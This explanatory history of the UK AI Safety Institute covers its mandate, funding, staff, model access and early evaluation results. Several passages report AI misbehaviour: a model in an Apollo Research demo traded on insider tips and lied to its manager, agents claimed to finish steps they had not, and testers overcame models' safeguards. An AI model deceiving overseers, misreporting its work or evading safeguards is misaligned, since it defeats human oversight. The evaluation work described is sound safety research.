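# The UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to February 2025

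## Founding, mandate, money and staff

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a British government body that tested the most capable AI models and reported to ministers on their risks. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched it on 2 November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, as the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a committee of MPs. Throughout those fifteen months the institute was a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry for research and digital policy, and not an agency of its own. It had no powers in law, so it had to work through expertise and the goodwill of AI developers. (A later government decided to disband DSIT, as Computer Weekly reported in July 2026, but that came well after the change of name.)

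### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a smaller team, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair in June and renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Markson's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The team was modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

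"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), acknowledges that people dispute the term. It also includes narrow systems, which are built for one task, in the institute's remit if they have a high potential for harm.

In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", and leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their new models. Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), described the institute as one of two outcomes of the summit. But *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee,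 said that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened.

When the institute launched, it took over the Taskforce's research team and evaluations, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The Taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up the country's AI capabilities, remained with policy officials in DSIT.

### The mandate

DSIT gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" to the UK and the world from sudden, unforeseen advances in AI. This is a more modest aim than making AI safe, because the institute measures and warns while others have to act on its warnings.

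The founding paper set out three functions. The institute would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. An evaluation, in this vocabulary, is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or how well its protections hold, with no pass or fail attached. DSIT expected the early ones to cover four areas:

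- Dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to somebody planning a cyberattack, a chemical or biological weapon, or a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, such as psychological effects on users, biased outputs, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions. DSIT expected to study some of these only after release, from usage data and reports of incidents.
- System safety and security, above all the strength of safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. DSIT wrote flatly that the safeguards of 2023 could not stop a determined attacker.
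- Loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene, and also its usefulness for building more powerful AI.

By February 2024 Hogarth had narrowed the work on misuse to cyber offence and chemical and biological capabilities, because he judged that these could cause large-scale harm. The heading "loss of control" had become "autonomous systems" and now covered agents, which are models given software tools and run in a loop so that they can carry out tasks in many steps. Hogarth explained the interest in agents three months later, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Most worries at the time concerned models that gave out dangerous knowledge, rather like an uncensored search engine, whereas an agent might help criminals carry out actions they could not manage alone. The institute therefore built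 its own agents, and Hogarth reported that it ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Evaluators want good agents because a badly built one makes the underlying model look weaker than it is. DSIT's founding paper had already listed such underestimates among its research problems.

By November 2024 the institute combined several methods of evaluation, which its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, described in *Our First Year*. In automated benchmarks, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, a specialist in a particular threat works through scenarios with the model in depth. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with the help of AI, and researchers measure whether the help made a difference. Only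 the uplift studies directly measure the risk a government fears, that a person can do more damage with the model than without it.

DSIT gave several reasons for the government to do this work even though the companies had their own testers. Companies tested to no common standard, most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the firms that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. A public body would be free of commercial pressure. DSIT also held that only governments could run tests that require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, and Donelan added in her letter that such tests could expose a private company to legal trouble. The last reason was that ministers could not regulate the technology well without understanding it better than they did in 2023.

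DSIT also proposed the institute as a trusted go-between for sharing information. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell one another, and developers had no clear channel to the government. The argument about secret knowledge seems the strongest of these arguments, because no private auditor could have filled that gap. An independent auditor with enough access could in principle have supplied common standards and verification, though in 2023 very few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems.

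DSIT said the institute was not a regulator and would not decide what the regulations should be. The institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. Ilott and Leung repeated the point a year later, writing that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

Critics saw AISI's lack of power as the main flaw in its design. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, objected that AISI could neither block the release of a dangerous model nor demand further tests or safety measures first. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion that testing means little unless the authorities have a statutory power to keep a product off the market. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluation was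 not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. By his account, nobody had a test that a licensing system could rely on to pass a model as safe. But the authorities could order more testing, or delay a release while a known fault is repaired, without needing such a test, if the law gave them the power.

The case that the institute's leaders made for it also went somewhat beyond its mandate. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, argued to TIME that decisions about advanced AI should rest with a body that genuinely represents the public. Under the founding paper, the institute made no such decisions but supplied evidence to ministers, who at that time had no law under which to act on it. By its first anniversary, its stated mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI systems are, which was simpler and closer to its daily work.

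### Money

The government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce. In the institute's founding paper, DSIT promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The paper did not include a figure for the yearly amount.

The £100 million often quoted as the institute's budget was for the whole Taskforce, including the two jobs that stayed in DSIT, so it is a poor guide to what the institute itself had. TIME used it to estimate that the institute had around ten times the budget of its US counterpart, but did not say what period either sum covered. The ratio is therefore rough, though the British institute clearly had much more money.

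Actual spending is harder to establish. The expenditure summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) breaks down a total of £13.1 billion but has no separate line for the institute. It lists agencies and arm's-length bodies by name but groups the ministry's own teams under broad headings, some worth hundreds of millions of pounds. The AI Security Institute's website now gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, but that figure dates from after the change of name and does not show what the institute spent in its first fifteen months. For comparison, the two-day summit at Bletchley Park cost the ministry £27.7 million, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request.

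As well as funding, the institute received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers that included Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* put the resulting increase in the country's AI computing capacity at thirtyfold.

In May 2024 Donelan announced that the institute would also give £8.5 million in grants for "systemic" AI safety, the study of how institutions and infrastructure can withstand harms AI might cause. Hogarth reasoned that many risks come from the setting in which people use a model rather than from the model itself, so a government should assess society's resilience as well as the model's dangers. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the programme, with the national research funder UKRI and the Alan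 Turing Institute as partners, DIGIT reported.

The scheme continued after the change of government in July 2024. That October the new ministers opened a first round of £4 million, enough for about twenty projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. Each project could receive up to £200,000, a limit that Clark (2024), a DSIT minister, confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*.

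### Leaders

Ian Hogarth, the chair, was a technology investor and entrepreneur. He and Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's adviser on AI policy, recruited the first researchers. Hogarth also wrote the progress reports that provide much of what is publicly known about the institute's early months. The external advisory board that supported him included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. The two serving security officials gave the institute a tie to the intelligence world well before it added "security" to its name.

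DSIT also said in the founding paper that it would soon begin the process of appointing a chief executive. A year later Oliver Ilott was the institute's director, and he and Leung signed its account of its first year.

Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, left the company in October 2023 and took a large pay cut, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024). By May 2024 she was the institute's chief technology officer. Much of her work was turning a new office into one that could do serious research. She hired staff and designed and oversaw the evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, along with more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control.

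Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director in February 2024. He had co-led a team at Google Brain that worked on proving theorems with neural networks, then a safety team at OpenAI, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. His best-known idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too difficult to check directly. Hogarth recalled a candidate telling him in July 2023 that the Taskforce might attract some good people but perhaps never anyone like Irving. Yarin Gal, an associate professor, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, also served as research directors, and Summerfield led the work on societal impacts.

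### Staff

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one AI researcher, Rajkumar. The institute had 23 technical researchers by early February 2024 and more than 30 by May, not counting policy and operations staff. In February 2024 a minister, Bhatti, told Parliament that the institute and DSIT's AI policy directorate together had roughly 200 officials (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so the researchers were a small minority.

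Hogarth's main measure of progress was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. This is more informative than a headcount, because a ministry can quickly fill posts with people who have never worked on a large model. But Hogarth did not define frontier experience, and in a team of that size one or two veterans can change the total considerably. Irving alone had eight years in machine learning, while the total for the whole staff rose by eighteen. The figures support the claim that the institute hired experienced people, but give little indication of whether it had enough of them or what their fields were.

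Two well-known figures left early. David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped to set up the Taskforce, returned after six months to academic work and advocacy on AI safety. In October 2023 the Taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, from the organisation Humane Intelligence, as a research director. techUK (2024) described her as an expert in evaluating the social harms of frontier models. By February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to look for other ways of working together. Hogarth wrote that this was partly so that she could continue her other projects. He announced Summerfield's appointment in the same report, so the institute still had a senior researcher on social questions.

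Three sources told Martin Coulter of Reuters that Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, dismissed Rajkumar as a senior policy adviser in July 2024, after the election. Rajkumar announced his departure publicly but did not say that anyone had ended his contract.

Pay was the obvious obstacle to recruitment, as Leung's case shows. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an advertisement published after the institute became the AI Security Institute, offered £85,000 to £135,000 a year. To compensate, the institute could offer a public role and, as TIME suggested, distance from the conflicts of interest that researchers face inside companies. In May 2024 a committee of MPs praised its "impressive and growing" team but, Research Professional News reported, still urged the next government to help the institute recruit.

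Hogarth had set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. It is unclear whether the institute reached it, because Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their anniversary account that November and no published year-end figure has been found. The institute now says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, so it did continue to grow.

### The San Francisco office

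On 20 May 2024 Donelan announced that the institute would open its first overseas office, in San Francisco, that summer. The city had many AI researchers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had their headquarters there. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* reported that Donelan also wanted to work more closely with the US government, including on shared research and joint evaluations. The office was to open with a team of technical staff under a research director, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The government did not say how many people it would hire.

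Two days later Sunak called a general election, which he lost in July. At the end of August, Coulter reported, citing one person close to DSIT, that the new government was considering dropping the office as part of a wider search for savings. Staff there would have earned market rates, which he put at more than $100,000 each. His source thought Labour also had a political motive, because cutting back on AI safety was an easy way to look different from the Conservatives.

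Later accounts contradict one another. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* that Labour would no longer contribute significantly to the office, but Coulter had described this only as under consideration. Computer Weekly wrote in its October report on the grants that the institute had announced the office's opening in May, but the institute had announced only a plan to open it. No reliable report has come to light that the office opened, nor has any announcement that the government cancelled it.

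## Access to company models and the first published results, to mid-2024

Because the institute had no legal powers, it could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Sunak had started negotiating access before the institute existed. In June 2023 he announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME reported that officials had agreed on the wording with the companies but not on what it meant in practice.

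The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and examine its inner workings. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, since giving it to one government would encourage other governments to ask. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

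The two sides then agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask testers to identify themselves, because a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, and Irving argued that a model able to give detailed advice on the first could do the same for the second. The rule weakened one of DSIT's arguments for a public tester, which was that it would have secret knowledge. Testers could use that knowledge to design questions and judge answers, but could not include it in the questions.

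### The Bletchley testing agreement

The text agreed at the summit on 2 November 2023 was cautious. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI companies "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to test the next generation of models, both before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. No company promised in the text to hand over a model, and the participants set no dates and did not define access. They also made each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders tested the models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so this gave Britain a rather weak claim on their models, although governments remained free to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere.

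Sunak described the outcome in much stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that the announcement gave few details. Sunak did not explain whether or how it differed from the June promise, or whether governments would get the models' weights.

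Accounts differ on how many companies agreed. The official text lists ten industry names, but Google and Google DeepMind appear separately, so it covers nine companies. Quartz named four that had agreed to deepen access: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also named four, but with Microsoft in place of Inflection AI. The counts may differ partly because some include all the companies that supported joint testing in principle, and others only those that offered Britain access to their models.

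### Which companies gave access

In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release. According to Computer Weekly's summary of the finding, three of the four major developers had failed to provide access they had agreed to.

The three companies had broken a promise if Sunak's announcement counts as one, but they had broken no specific commitment in the written text, in which they only recognised that testing together was important. Even the June 2023 wording, "early or priority access", does not clearly mean access before release. Still, Sunak had announced testing before release as something agreed with companies present at the summit, so the public had good reason to expect it.

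The institute replied in May in its fourth progress report. Hogarth wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, and that leading companies had shown "real engagement". His account is consistent with Politico's if the institute had tested one model from one company. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people told TIME that the institute had tested it before its launch, and two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known.

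Anthropic followed in June 2024. The institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*. Anthropic's safety policy did not require a full round of tests, because the company judged the model too small an advance on its predecessor. Anthropic published its own conclusion that the model posed no risk of catastrophic harm, but not the institute's findings. The institute and its US counterpart ran their first joint tests later that year.

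Google's later conduct showed that access to one model did not guarantee access to the next. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies pledged to disclose whether governments took part in their testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the institute had tested the new model, Google did not answer, although it had given the institute earlier Gemini models. Sixty British lawmakers then accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI, the campaign group that published their letter, argued that Google had broken the pledge by not answering. Google replied that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5, as it had Google's other models, but acknowledged that it had shared the model only after release.

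The public often cannot tell which companies have given access to their models. In January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3. The minister, Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

That September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release. It reversed that decision in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. The institute's access thus depended on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.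 In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

### The testing approach of February 2024

On 9 February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) explained how it chose and tested models. It could not test every model, so it picked those most likely to have harmful capabilities, using as rough guides the computing power used to train a model and how easily people would be able to use it. Testing began with automated question sets, which gave a broad but shallow picture and showed specialists where to examine a model more closely.

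The institute kept the details of its methods secret so that nobody could manipulate the results, and it planned to publish only some of its findings. It described its work as a "secondary check" on the companies' own testing and gave them feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy. The secrecy makes sense because a model trained on the test questions would score well without being more capable or safer, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how good most of the tests are.

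The same document contained some early findings from work prepared for the Bletchley summit:

- The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over the two years.
- The security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared models with experts on each. It concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of them. This rested on expert judgement, because nobody measured how novices did without a model.
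- The institute asked a model for career advice for invented teenagers. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to one who liked French and history and had affluent parents, but only 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent.
- Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, had a model manage a portfolio for a fictional company under financial pressure. The model traded on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager.
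- Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for deliberately planted flaws. The weaker model missed them about half the time.

The institute warned that it intended the summit demonstrations to show policymakers the state of the field, not to serve as robust research. The Apollo test was a single example in a simulated company, so the 70% figure is not an estimate of how often models would behave this way in real use. The career-advice experiment is easier to interpret because the institute changed one detail of the profile and measured the difference in the advice.

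### Inspect

The institute wrote software called Inspect to run tests like these repeatedly and on many models. Each test in Inspect has three steps.

The tester first prepares a set of tasks. A task can be a question with a known answer, an open question with a marking guide written by a specialist, or an assignment to carry out on a computer.

Inspect then runs the model on each task. For a simple question, it sends the text and records the reply. For an agent test, it also connects the model to a "scaffold", a set of tools and instructions. In the institute's tests, the scaffold let the model write and run Python code, enter commands and edit files. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or reaches its text limit.

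The last step is scoring. When a question has only one right answer, the software can check for it automatically. For open answers, a second language model does the marking using the specialist's guide, and the institute compares a sample of the model's marks with those of human experts.

Capture-the-flag challenges suit this design well. In these security exercises, a competitor has to find a string of text, the "flag", hidden in a computer system, which takes work such as writing a script or querying a server. The software only has to check whether the model has produced the right string, so nobody has to judge how well it approached the task.

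The institute released Inspect in early May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. TIME reported that by January 2025 it had become popular among businesses and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in 2026 that AI safety non-profits worldwide had adopted the institute's evaluation tools. Neither source gave the number of users. Other testers can use the free software to build and run comparable tests, but they cannot repeat the institute's own tests when the questions are private.

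The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that automated tests do not mirror real use and that nobody should draw strong claims from them alone. The institute was piloting a system with three levels of testing. Automated tests took a few days. If they turned up something worrying, testers spent one or two weeks examining the model by hand. The most serious cases got several weeks of red-teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies.

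### The results of May 2024

The institute published its first detailed results on 20 May 2024, from tests it had run in April. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models from major developers. All five were already in public use, so this was not pre-deployment testing. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but publicly it identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Later models have performed far better.

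**Cyber.** The institute tested the models on 83 public capture-the-flag challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones written by its own experts. Each model had three attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. At university level, they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Cryptography was the hardest subject overall.

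The institute used private challenges as well because models might have seen the public ones and their solutions in training. Models did about as well on the private set, and the institute took this as evidence that memory did not explain the scores. With only ten private challenges, though, the institute could easily have missed a moderate difference.

**Chemistry and biology.** The models answered more than 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology, which includes the use of laboratory robots. They had to write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. The institute found that most of the models performed at a similar level to human experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did, and Green was slightly weaker than the experts. Purple beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in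 advanced biology. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes invented functions that did not exist.

The institute summarised this as knowledge on a par with "PhD-level experts", but the comparison group was small, and some of its members may not have had a doctorate, since the institute also accepted relevant work experience. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question in advanced chemistry and in automation. In advanced biology, eleven experts each answered some of the questions. With so few people, one unusually strong or weak expert could shift the human score noticeably.

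However, the experts knew the format of the questions, could search the web and had up to an hour for each answer, which makes it more impressive that the models matched them.

The marking is a further source of doubt. A language model marked the answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the institute checked its marks against those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce:

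κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the automated marker and the humans, and 0.8 among the humans themselves. If two markers would agree on 40% of answers by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.52 means they agree on about 71% of answers, and 0.8 means they agree on 88%.

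The automated marker was clearly less reliable than a second human, but few of its errors would have produced a false claim of expertise. Less than 1% of the time, it accepted as correct an answer that humans had judged incorrect. The marker and the humans disagreed about what counted as partially correct, so Yellow's weaker result, which reflected incomplete answers, is less certain than the general finding. The institute wrote that it had improved the marker since the tests.

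The evidence therefore suggests only that most of these models could answer specialist written questions about as well as a handful of experts with a search engine. It does not show that they could plan or carry out a research project. The institute acknowledged that it had tested knowledge retrieval. It was developing longer scientific tasks and was already running human uplift studies.

**Agents.** The institute measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled software engineer would need to complete it. Short tasks, such as repairing a fault on a Linux computer, took under an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take four to twenty hours. Purple and Blue, the two best models, completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some attempts reached early milestones. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute did not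 try it on the long ones.

On the short tasks, models often made small mistakes such as syntax errors. On the long tasks, they began with good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished. A better scaffold might have raised the scores somewhat, since the institute's scored 25% on the GAIA benchmark, against 32% for the leader.

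**Safeguards.** The institute found that it could overcome the protections of all four models it reported on in this part of the exercise.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

Three days before these results came out, the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued that such testing could not establish whether AI was safe. It objected that the AI Safety Institute could not block a release, and it also made several criticisms of the tests themselves, based on interviews with dozens of specialists.

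One concern was that access was too shallow. Testers usually sent prompts through the company's interface and could not inspect the model's training data, which made it hard to detect capabilities that nobody had thought to test. Another was that the model a company submits may differ from the one it sells, because small changes to a product can alter its behaviour or undo its protections. The institute tested a "near-final" Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later, so the released version could still have differed, though perhaps only slightly. Developers could also train a model on the test questions, a problem the institute partly addressed by using private questions.

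The broadest objection was that safety depends on where and how people use a system. Testing a language model reveals little about a particular app built on it, unlike a drug trial, which reveals something about the drug's intended use. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and test products in the settings where they are used, and called for legal powers to demand models, training data and documentation. It later repeated the argument in a longer study, concluding that evaluations are useful but cannot establish a product's safety on their own, as IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported.

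The institute had already conceded much of this in its May results. It described its findings as a snapshot, warned that people might use models in ways its tests had not anticipated, and repeated that it was not vouching for any model's safety. These caveats are a fair defence against the charge that it promised too much, but they do not resolve the limits on its access to models.

Irving accepted that those limits mattered. He told TIME that some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could only take place inside the companies, at least with the access the institute then had. The institute also lacked the staff and equipment to examine a frontier model's weights. If it acquired them, he said, it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely". It also wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, a concern he thought was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

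## Joint tests with the United States before release, late 2024

On 1 April 2024 Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed an agreement for their AI safety institutes to work together, as Donelan told MPs in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the partners planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information as far as the law and their contracts allowed. They also planned to carry out at least one joint test on a model that was already public.

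Testing before release still needed the companies' consent. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described these as a framework for access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies. That autumn the two institutes went further than the April plan by testing two unreleased models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

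### How a test worked

The tests were joint in a fairly loose sense. Each institute ran its own tests, mostly on different tasks, and the two compared methods, discussed what the findings meant and published them together.

Before the model arrived, the institute designed and reviewed its experiments and drafted the report with gaps for the results, according to its October 2024 post on early lessons. It prepared early because testers have little time to think when a company is about to release a model. Deciding beforehand what to measure also makes it harder to pick out the most striking numbers afterwards. To keep the work secret, staff used one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

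The first joint report, by US AISI and UK AISI, sets out what happened once the developer opened access for a limited period:

1. Staff ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read through the results, looking for faults that were holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment to remove those faults.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
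4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up the findings, which they shared with the developer before the release.

The repairs matter because a model can fail a task for trivial reasons, such as answering in the wrong format, that a real user would soon work around. Staff tuned the prompts on separate practice tasks because tuning them on the real test would have inflated the scores.

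### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on 19 November. They compared the upgraded model with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the US institute also compared it with OpenAI's o1-preview.

For cyber, the UK institute used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Fifteen came from a public student competition, and security specialists had written the other 32 privately. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it, on a scale from 0 to 6:

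- Level 1, "technical non-expert", is a novice in security who has some technical background, for example a software engineer.
- Level 2, "cybersecurity apprentice", is somebody with one to three years of professional experience.
- Level 3 is a practitioner with three to ten years, and level 4 a veteran expert.
- Levels 5 and 6 are the skills of a nation state, with moderate or ample resources.

Most of the tasks were at levels 1 and 2, a few were at 3 and 4, and none were higher. A single task could also have different ratings for different skills. For example, breaking into a machine might take apprentice-level skill in exploiting a flaw but only novice-level skill with networks. The institute left out social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious software and knowledge of critical infrastructure, so the scores cover only part of what an attacker does.

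The institute gave each model ten attempts at each task and reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. If a model has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task within ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model that succeeds only 10% of the time would therefore have about a 65% chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous way to score a model, but it fits the threat because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again.

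The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the 29 novice-level tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice-level tasks. The June version, the best of the reference models, solved 82% and 29% respectively. GPT-4o solved 52% of the novice-level tasks and none of the apprentice-level ones.

The apprentice-level gap looks more meaningful than it is. Out of 14 tasks, 36% is five and 29% is four, so the new model's lead was a single task. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. When every task counts as either 0 or 1, this gives:

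standard error = √(0.36 × 0.64) ÷ √14 ≈ 0.48 ÷ 3.74 ≈ 0.13

If the institute had picked a different 14 tasks of the same kind, the score could easily have moved by 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap between the models. Some of that uncertainty cancels out in a comparison because both models tried the same tasks, but a lead of one task is still very weak evidence that one model is better. The new Claude had no lead in the US institute's test on 40 public challenges from professional competitions, where it solved 32.5% and the best reference model solved 35%.

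In what may be the most informative part of the cyber work, testers manually gave the model hints or corrected its course on three tasks it had failed, to find out how much human help it needed. In one, which required exploiting three weaknesses, the model consistently identified two but could not complete the core of the attack even with more hints. In another, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. In the third, testers supplied the right strategy and some of the code, but it still failed to produce a working attack. This suggests that a novice could not have made up for the model's failures with a little guidance, at least on tasks like these.

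The other tests covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. For these, the institute reported the success rate for single attempts. It used fourteen groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own.

| Area | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 66% | 64% |
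| Machine learning | 5% | 0% |
| General reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Each figure is an average over groups of tasks, with every group counted equally regardless of size. In software engineering, the new Claude beat its predecessor in three of six groups and lost in the other three. In general reasoning it led GPT-4o by 12 points, but about eight came from one small group of tasks on calculating the profit from various activities, where it scored 87% and GPT-4o 37%. The 5% in machine learning is the average of 10% on repairing faulty training runs and zero on removing duplicates from a large dataset. On the duplicates task, the new Claude tried more varied solutions than the other models but never tested its programs on a sample of the data.

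The institutes had also tailored their agents mainly to the two Claude models, so the comparison between those two is fairer than the comparison with GPT-4o, which might have done better with agents tailored to it.

The UK institute concluded that the safeguards in the version it tested would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests. Researchers had earlier found the same of other public models.

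### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. This time they did not test safeguards, and the version they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version.

The testers' software could carry out an agent's commands only if they were in a fixed format, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged that the early version of o1 often had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again. They warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

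One set of results suggests that the faults substantially lowered o1's scores. In a group of 1,000 tasks, the model had to work with tools that might be broken. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier version that OpenAI had released in September. A newer model could be worse at this for some other reason, but so large a drop looks more like a formatting problem than a loss of ability. In software engineering, o1 scored 50% against Claude's 67%, and this group of tasks accounts for about seven of those 17 points. Both models scored 2% in machine learning. In general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and o1-preview 58%.

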